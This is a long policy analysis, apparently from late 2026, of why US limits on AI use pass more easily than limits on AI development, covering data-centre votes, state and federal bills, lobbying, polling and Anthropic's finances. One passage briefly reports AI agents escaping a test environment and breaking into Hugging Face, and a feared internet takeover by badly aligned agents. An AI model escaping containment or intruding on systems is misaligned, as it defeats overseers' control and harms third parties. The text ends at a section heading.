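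On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the grid. The same day, ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres too. According to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, campaigners found in October that some construction permits were still getting through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made builders apply on paper.

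The environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its audit. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. News stories then said Texas had lifted its freeze, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had resumed approving power, and that approval matters more than the permit for most projects. Abbott had lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium when she takes office in January.

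The Texas pause holds back less than the size of ERCOT's queue suggests, because most of the projects in it will never be built. In August the queue contained more than 1,800 projects with a potential demand of over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier.

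Voters were more decisive than legislators. They considered about 45 local data-centre measures on 3 November, and by early the next morning restrictions had passed in 33 places and were on course to pass in six more. One place had voted no, and five had not reported. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* took the figures of 45 and 33 from the website Data Centers on the Ballot that morning. Many reports give 33 as the number passed, although it comes from this unfinished count, and Landes (2026) later repeated it in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

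National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives a completed count of 41 local measures decided in ten states, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40. The exception was in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand residents, where voters declined to require public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects. Other totals vary with what each tracker includes, but the industry won only once in each. A consultancy cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 approvals in November, nearly half of them in Ohio. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives figures for the whole year from the election reference site Ballotpedia, in which voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided.

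In Trenton, Ohio, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, and in Perry 87% approved restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). But some measures last only 180 days, and many apply only above a threshold. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that one of the toughest measures, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

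A threshold of 25 megawatts allows ordinary data centres but blocks the much larger ones that AI developers want, so the measures are well targeted at AI, whatever the voters' reasons. They have much less effect on the total supply of compute. Ohio has more than 200 projects planned or under construction, and those with permits will mostly go ahead because state law often protects existing approvals. Builders can also try another town if one refuses them. National Law Review expects rents at existing data centres to rise as new ones become harder to build, which would make compute somewhat more expensive, whether it is used for training or customer service.

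Local governments had been acting for months before the vote. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported in August that at least 76 had attempted a moratorium or a permanent ban, most of them successfully. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would go further, banning data centres of 25 megawatts or more across the state. According to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates* (2026), the amendment's backers needed 413,488 valid signatures by 1 July to put it on the 2026 ballot. It did not qualify, and they are still collecting signatures.

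States have also begun to withdraw tax breaks for data centres. Ohio had expected its exemption to cost 136 million dollars in 2026 but lost 1.6 billion, about 5% of its tax revenue. TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* reports that Governor Mike DeWine then paused new applications. Virginia and Georgia each lost almost 2 billion dollars. Washington has ended its exemption for replacement equipment, and Maine has excluded data centres from an exemption for business equipment.

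Losing an exemption has the same effect on a buyer as a new tax, but the tax is small. If it adds 7% to the price of equipment, roughly the sales tax in much of Ohio, a developer with a fixed budget would buy about 6.5% less. If every data centre in the world paid this tax, the formula for a single cut gives a delay of nine days at the old pace of progress. These states wanted their revenue back, and nothing suggests they meant to slow AI. Brennen's account of state laws up to July 2026 mentions no charge on chips, training runs or tokens, and no government appears to have enacted a tax to delay AI.

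### Rules for developers

California's SB 1047 is the closest any American legislature has come to setting direct conditions on training. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued to enforce it. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

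A year later he signed SB 53, which Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, describes as the first comprehensive attempt in the country to require safety and transparency reporting for the most powerful AI. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Both laws require developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, to adopt a safety framework, assess critical risks and report serious incidents. The laws give officials new information, but they don't restrict what a developer can train as long as it files the required documents.

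Few other states have followed California and New York. Brennen found that a handful introduced similar bills in 2026 and that, as of early July, only Illinois was about to enact one, SB 315, which had passed the legislature. It would go further than the California and New York laws by requiring developers to arrange an outside audit every year. Connecticut adopted only the earlier laws' protection of employees who report dangers, and left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits. An audit might embarrass a company into changing its plans, but none of these laws gives an auditor or an official the power to stop a training run.

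The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act contains no express power to halt training. A developer that expects to lose access to the European market might abandon a model early, but it could also finish the model and use it internally or sell it elsewhere.

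According to The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, the United States' Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models and rejects what President Trump's administration considers overly burdensome regulation, though it includes measures on national security. Brennen notes that the administration has also restricted or delayed the release of some cutting-edge models on national-security grounds. It is therefore willing to intervene in deployment without a general licensing law.

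On 29 September 2026 Trump announced an agreement with leading technology companies, usually called the White House Accord. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) names Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia as participants and describes the agreement as "morally binding", with each company responsible for the safety of its own AI. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, and a company could have stopped a training run over an auditor's findings without it.

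### Proposals to halt development

Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines broadly as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version on 24 September. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department set safety rules, so, unlike SB 53 or the RAISE Act, it could stop a training run. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither had left committee by late November.

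Some groups that want stricter rules have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but he preferred a more measured approach, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged that people in industry and elsewhere objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

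The November election improved the bill's chances, but it is still unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and one of the original sponsors, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence to head the party's agenda from the first day. The sponsors must reintroduce the present bills because they lapse when the old Congress ends in early January. The bill's two months in committee are weak evidence of how it would fare in the next Congress, since they came at the end of a Republican one. However, Landes doubts that all Democrats would support a measure with prison terms of up to 20 years, and most bills will still need 60 of 100 votes to get through the Senate. Trump could then veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

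### What the tally can show

The record broadly supports the commenter's prediction. States have enacted many limits on the use of AI, but no American law in force lets an official stop a training run because the model would be too capable. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that tracks these laws, likewise finds that most state AI laws place duties on businesses that use AI as well as on developers.

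Most bills to limit AI use also fail, so the difference in success rates is less clear than the difference in totals. About one in seven of the companion-chatbot bills passed, and Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that 29 of more than 280 health-care AI bills, or roughly 10%, had become law. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* tracked over 600 state AI bills of every kind in 2024, of which nearly 100 passed. There are far fewer frontier-model bills, but if legislators introduced five or six in 2026 and Illinois enacted one, they passed at about the same rate as the others.

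The bills are also not a random sample. Legislators tend not to introduce bills they expect to lose, so the toughest measures may be missing. Governor Newsom decided a large share of the cases, vetoing four of the seven California bills in the table and signing three. Another governor might have signed SB 1047, and the record would then look quite different. Federal pressure may also have shaped the results. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws they considered burdensome, but exempted laws on child safety and data-centre infrastructure. Brennen found a good deal of legislation in both areas the following year, though he thinks both would have attracted attention anyway.

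Restrictions on data centres are the main difficulty for the prediction, because they limit an input to training and voters approved nearly every one that reached the ballot. A national law also restricts capability development on purpose. Since October 2022, the United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to hold back Chinese military AI. Limits on development seem able to pass when they keep a data centre away from voters' homes or slow a foreign rival. Limits on a country's own leading developers, imposed because their models may become dangerous, have so far failed.

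A restriction's strength may affect its chances of becoming law as much as whether it targets use or development. Twice in California, the governor vetoed a broad bill and a narrower one on the same subject became law a year later. SB 1047 was followed by SB 53, which concerns development, and the first "No Robo Bosses Act" was followed by SB 947, which concerns use. The laws that passed mostly require a notice, a report or a human check. A fair test of whether the target matters would compare a strong limit on development, such as the Sanders-Casar pause, with an equally strong limit on use, such as a ban on replacing office workers with AI. No American state has enacted such a ban.

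## Why limits on use tend to pass more easily than limits on development

The commenter who predicted this pattern in 2022 did not explain it, but five factors plausibly do. AI that replaces workers or raises electricity bills harms people who notice it and vote, while nobody knows who the victims of a future dangerous model would be. Some of the people already harmed have organisations to represent them. They also work and live in places that governments already regulate. Limits on development would cost a few rich companies a lot of money and might help China, and legislators would have to define a danger that does not exist yet.

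### Victims who can be named

A legislative committee can hear from people AI has already harmed, such as a therapist who has lost patients to a chatbot or a family whose electricity bill rose after a data centre opened nearby. But nobody can testify about a catastrophe caused by a model that hasn't been trained yet. A legislator who prevented that catastrophe would also struggle to claim credit, because voters would never see it.

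Polls partly support this part of the explanation. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The pollsters questioned more than 2,500 people (iDNES.cz, *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*). Household bills may matter more than jobs. In an early poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses.

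Voters also worry about dangerous capabilities. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, more than saw a high risk to jobs. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Voters may have fewer chances to act on their worries about capabilities, since a town can hold a vote on a data centre but not on a training run.

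The companion-chatbot laws of 2026 are better evidence that identifiable victims matter. States run by both parties passed such laws, even though no union or profession gains much when a chatbot has to warn users that it is not human. Many of the laws protect children, and few politicians want to vote against that.

### Groups that already exist

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Everyone in the group benefits from a favourable law, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member would rather leave the work to others. Suppose a law is worth $100 million. If five firms share the benefit, each gains $20 million, and any one of them would pay for a $2 million campaign alone. If 100 million people share it, each gains a dollar and has no reason to write to a senator.

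Olson thought that large groups organise only when they can compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders cannot get, such as insurance or a professional journal. Their lobbying is then a by-product. Truck drivers joined the Teamsters for better wages, and their dues now also pay for lobbyists who can campaign against driverless trucks. Slower development of dangerous AI would benefit nearly everyone alive and people not yet born, but hardly any of them pay dues to an organisation that works towards it.

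The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning in the 1970s. He classified policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or are spread over many, and named each combination.

| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name | What usually happens | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | The beneficiaries lobby and few people resist | A ban on AI therapy, which protects licensed therapists at some cost to patients |
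| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Two organised sides fight | California's SB 947, with unions against the Chamber of Commerce |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Those who pay fight hard, and the rest need someone to rally them | California's SB 1047 and the Sanders-Casar bill |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | General opinion decides | A small tax on all AI subscriptions to fund public services |

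Limits on development mostly fall under what Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. In his account, such laws do pass, but they usually need a skilled advocate and often a scandal. Restrictions on data centres are harder to classify. Neighbours gain a good deal, and AI users everywhere pay slightly more. The builder loses one site but can try another town, so it has less reason to fight.

But organised workers do not always want restrictions. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) notes that unions have generally favoured data centres because they bring steady, well-paid construction jobs. Organised labour therefore often opposes the measures that voters approve most readily. Most office workers have neither a union nor a licensed profession to defend them, since only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union. Olson's theory helps explain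 why therapists have legal protection from AI and clerks do not, but it gives no reason to expect limits on use in general to pass.

### Places that officials already inspect

States license therapists and lawyers, inspect workplaces and regulate roads, while local governments decide what people may build. When a new AI rule falls in one of these areas, an existing office can enforce it. TechRadar cites figures from the research firm Heatmap Pro showing that over 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data-centre construction, and most could do so with zoning powers they already had. Research on new models takes place inside a few companies, and no American agency inspects it the way a state inspects a hospital.

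Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

In principle, a few AI laboratories should be easier to monitor than the many offices that use AI. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and he wants outside evaluators to have similar access to AI companies. Compliance with limits on use can be hard to check. To enforce SB 947, for example, an official may have to find out whether a manager actually reviewed a dismissal or just signed what the software recommended. Regulators' inexperience with laboratories is an obstacle to overseeing them, but much of it would go away with practice.

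Officials can already act quickly when a company is about to release a model. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the federal government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June over cybersecurity concerns. The halt limited deployment after the model had already been trained.

### Defining a danger in advance

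A judge can apply a ban on AI therapy without knowing anything about future models. The Sanders-Casar bill is much harder to apply, because its definition of superintelligence depends partly on whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody has a reliable test for that ability, and a regulator who discovered it in a finished model would be too late to prevent the model's development.

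Legislators can instead set a threshold of training compute, as California and New York did at 10^26 operations, but the threshold soon goes out of date. Hot Air (2026), a conservative opinion blog, says that today's most advanced models were trained with about 10^27 operations and that draft legislation circulated by Anthropic used a threshold of 10^25. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest models in just under three years will use a hundred times as much as today's, and a threshold that covers only the largest models now could by then cover many companies that legislators never meant to regulate.

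Governments do regulate dangers they cannot describe in advance. A drug company must test a new compound before selling it, even though the law does not list every way the compound might cause harm. A licence to train models could likewise require developers to show that their plans are safe, but they would need better tests than now exist. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, as Common Dreams (2026) reports.

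Vagueness also causes trouble for limits on use. Colorado's broad law against algorithmic discrimination ran into this problem before legislators narrowed it. By contrast, the data-centre measures that voters approved are often as easy to interpret as a 25-megawatt limit. Precise rules seem to do better than vague ones whether they would delay development or use, but precise rules about use are easier to write.

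### Lobbying and the cost to developers

A serious limit on development could cost a leading company billions of dollars, so it has a strong financial reason to spend a few million opposing it. Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to filings described in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a record for the company. These amounts add up to $5.79 million, but *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, gives a total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

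According to POGO's figures, lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia grew by 61% in a year. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, and its 2026 spending had already passed that amount by September. Anthropic spent slightly more than $1 million in its largest quarter of 2025, and OpenAI did not spend that much in any quarter until 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

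Established technology companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) counts $20 million in the first quarter from 11 technology companies and their trade associations. Much of this lobbying concerned other subjects, such as children's safety, tariffs and copyright, so the totals overstate what companies spent resisting limits on AI.

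### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign money backed both lighter and stricter AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 to support light federal rules, with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that, by its own count, the network raised $125 million in the second half of that year. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, followed a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

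Public First spent more than its rival, Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent over $63 million, by its own figures, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Federal filings up to 20 October, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, show about $39 million from groups that favour stronger safeguards and $34 million from Leading the Future. Both sides of the regulation debate therefore had money in these elections, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Still, both networks rely heavily on technology money and promote AI.

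The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, but he lost by 39% to 35%. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48 candidates, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's winners were in safe seats. It also spent $2 million on Byron Donalds, the new governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

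Money is more useful for stopping a federal law than for passing one, because opponents can stop a bill in the House, in the Senate or at the president's desk. This applies to any federal limit on AI, but states and towns can also limit use without waiting for Congress. A state can protect its therapists and a town can refuse a data centre, and companies cannot easily fight hundreds of local campaigns at once. A ban on training in one state, however, might only move the work elsewhere. California is a partial exception because so many leading developers are there, which helps explain why they fought SB 1047 so hard.

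### The China argument

Opponents of slower development argue, rightly or not, that it would let China take the lead. President Trump has resisted a slowdown on these grounds, and even Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. This argument is harder to make against a limit on use, such as a ban on AI therapists.

Most voters do not seem to find competition with China a decisive argument against limits on development. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports a CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters from 14 to 18 October 2026. It found that 52% wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress adopted safety rules, while 32% wanted development to continue so that the United States would not fall behind China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competition with China highly important.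 But among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement in the CNBC poll, nearly 55% wanted development to continue and 27% wanted a pause. A Republican president has more reason to follow their views than those of voters overall.

People can accept the argument for outpacing China and still want AI development to slow down. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but Americans generally favoured slowing it down.

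### What voters choose when they have alternatives

Large majorities wanted slower AI long before 2026. In an August 2023 survey of 1,001 Americans commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that in a survey a month later, 63% of 1,118 respondents said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, according to the consumer group Public Citizen.

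Congress would have slowed AI years ago if public opinion alone decided policy. It may not have done so partly because many people who say they want a pause would settle for something else. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, published as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), made respondents choose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on more powerful AI until research showed that such systems were safe.

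| More popular choice | Less popular choice |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards: 78% | No regulation: 8% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's: 63% | No regulation: 17% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards: 66% | Ban on AI more powerful than today's: 21% |
| Ban on a local data centre: 57% | Local data centre with no AI rules: 21% |
| Local data centre with AI safeguards: 47% | Ban on a local data centre: 38% |

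Support for banning more powerful AI fell by two thirds when respondents could choose standards instead. Support for banning a local data centre fell by only one third when they could choose safeguards, so opposition to data centres appears firmer. The comparison is rough because the data-centre safeguards included help for workers, and the sample came from people who volunteer for online surveys.

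In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they had shown they could control it. The question included no alternatives or drawbacks, so the forced choices are a better guide to what respondents would support in a real debate. Polls on jobs have a similar weakness. In a Milken Institute-Harris poll reported by Fortune (2026), 80% wanted government programmes to help the workforce adapt to AI, but people can support such programmes without wanting to forbid employers to replace staff.

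### Reasons to doubt the explanation

Strong limits on use have also had trouble becoming law. Governor Newsom vetoed two bills that would have required a person in driverless trucks, as well as the first "No Robo Bosses Act", and employers can oppose such measures through a chamber of commerce in every state. Users may also come to oppose them. In the ABC poll, 50% of Americans said that AI was good for them personally, although 57% thought it bad for society. Nearly half of the voters in the Fox News poll used AI at least monthly. A broad ban on use would take away tools they already have, whereas a limit on training the next model would not. As more people come to depend on AI at work, limits on use could become harder to pass than limits on development.

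Governments and researchers have also held back development in the past. A list titled *Why stopping the development of AGI is hard but doable* quotes the researcher Matthijs Maas, who finds many cases of restraint, even for technologies that had looked strategically valuable and almost inevitable. He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because undeployed technologies are hard to study. A sceptical reply on the same page argues that most people are selfish, and that even a small chance of enormous benefits from AI would outweigh their fear of it.

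In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been hurt. Scientists largely complied until participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety conditions, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded. This was a limit on development to guard against a hypothetical danger, which should be very difficult to achieve according to the five-part explanation. But the field was small, relied on public money and had few products to sell, whereas today's AI developers have investors, customers and rivals.

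The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more worrying precedent. Governments agreed fairly easily to ban the development of biological weapons, but they had no reliable way to check that others complied. The Soviet Union secretly ran a large programme for years afterwards.

### The companies change their position

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei gave this as one of two reasons for his September essay, which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He feared that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

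In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because he thought the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies should pace development. Employees of AI companies called for the same in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and some also endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, which went further, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with a waiting period and limits tied to safety, but still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

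The public's view of the pace of AI changed much less. In May, before the July attack, 71% of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, the AP-NORC poll found that 64% did. The polls may differ in method, but they give no sign of a surge in concern. The incidents seem to have affected people inside the companies more, who knew what the agents had done and could imagine what better ones might do.

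AI became an election issue. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have cared only about electricity bills. Just before the election, HR NEWS noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes.

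### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think that large AI companies want rules because the rules would protect them from competition. Safety campaigners might supply the moral argument for a licence that only the largest developers could afford. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans brought them customers.

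Hot Air accuses Amodei of trying to reserve the market for a few American companies and keep out Chinese models. It offers little evidence of his motives, but if it describes Anthropic's draft correctly, the draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations would cover companies whose models use only 1% of the compute of today's largest. Amodei replies that the regulation he has supported applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies.

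Charlie Bullock, policy director of the research group LawAI, approves of many of Amodei's proposals but does not believe Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he said that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted would override some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. In 2023, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked for regulation in public while lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI rules.

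A company could want rules that burden smaller rivals and do little to restrain its own research. To test Anthropic's position, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it. Until then, the company's lobbying is better evidence of its position than its essays are. Its decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is some evidence that it is willing to slow down, although a user quoted by Hot Air suspects it had merely fallen behind schedule.

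A limit on development can still be useful if large developers support it out of self-interest. If they expect to gain from the limit, they have less reason to fight it and it becomes easier to pass. In Wilson's terms, it moves from entrepreneurial politics towards client politics. The risk is that the companies also decide what the rule contains. Westover and Sheffield warn that developers could then continue dangerous work with official approval.

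### Whether the difference will last

The political advantage of limits on use probably depends a good deal on how visible the danger from development is. In the early 1960s Senator Estes Kefauver was struggling to pass stricter rules for medicines. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress unanimously passed a strengthened version of his bill. The law required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it, which went well beyond the safety failure that had caused the alarm.

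A visible danger can also produce a law that deals only with the visible part. In the 1950s scientists found radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in milk and in children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept testing underground and developing new warheads. The agreement allowed underground tests partly because they were less visible and partly because they were harder to detect.

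A serious AI accident could similarly lead legislators to demand better containment of AI agents during tests without limiting the pace of development. Kefauver had a bill ready when public opinion changed, and the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill could be in the same position. Without such an accident, limits on use will probably remain easier to pass, because therapists and the neighbours of data centres will keep lobbying anyway.

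## Whether limits on use also slow dangerous capabilities

If limits on use remain the easier ones to pass, people who fear a catastrophe need to know whether those limits would also delay dangerous capabilities. A limit on sales leaves the developer with less revenue to spend on chips, but it also frees chips that were serving customers, which the developer can use for research. The most detailed figures for comparing the two effects come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before a planned public share sale.

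### How much of the research customers pay for

In 2025 investors paid for most of Anthropic's work. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) puts its revenue at nearly $4.6 billion and its operating expenses at $12.65 billion, so customers covered 36% of the costs. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, with revenue of $4.5 billion. After the cost of inference, at most $1.8 billion of that revenue was left for research, enough to cover 44% of the research compute before paying any staff.

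Customers now pay for nearly everything. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the operating loss for the first half of 2026 was only $693 million, so revenue covered 96% of operating costs. The business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent on operations, and by the end of September the figure for the year had reached $6.6 billion, according to the data compiler Sacra. (Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year was mostly an accounting charge, because notes that convert into shares had risen in value along with the company.)

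Tom's Hardware calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That comes to about $10.7 billion for the half-year, compared with at least $5.9 billion spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Losing half its revenue, and the costs that go with it, would have left the company with $5.4 billion less, and its operations would have burned about $1.5 billion in cash over the six months. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*), so it could have covered losses of that size for decades without cutting research.

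Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its future purchases are much larger, and Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute contracts alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. At that rate, revenue would be $67 billion a year, which would cover 65% of the cost of those contracts if none of it went to salaries. If a rule then halved revenue, the contracts would cost $69 billion a year more than the company earned, and its cash would last less than two years.

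Understanding AI concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has promised to spend. A lasting limit on sales would therefore threaten the company's growth much more than its current research. Investors might also react before the company lost any revenue, because they buy shares for expected future profits. Google and Meta are less exposed, since they can fund AI research from advertising.

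### Where the freed chips go

Anthropic told investors that it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so chips used to serve customers can later be used to run experiments. SpaceX similarly said in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity to Anthropic there and at a sister site.

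Long contracts give developers a further reason to move chips to research, because they have to pay for the chips whether or not they use them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which it either could not cancel or would owe even if it did not use the compute. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, is an exception, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. But if Anthropic gave up those chips, SpaceX could use them to train Grok.

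A narrow rule might not free any chips for research. Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it has, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes demand for tokens across the industry as growing much faster than supply. If a state banned AI in one profession, customers in other fields would use the spare capacity, and neither revenue nor research would change much. A rule would free chips for research only if it removed more demand than is currently unmet.

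### An example with 100 units

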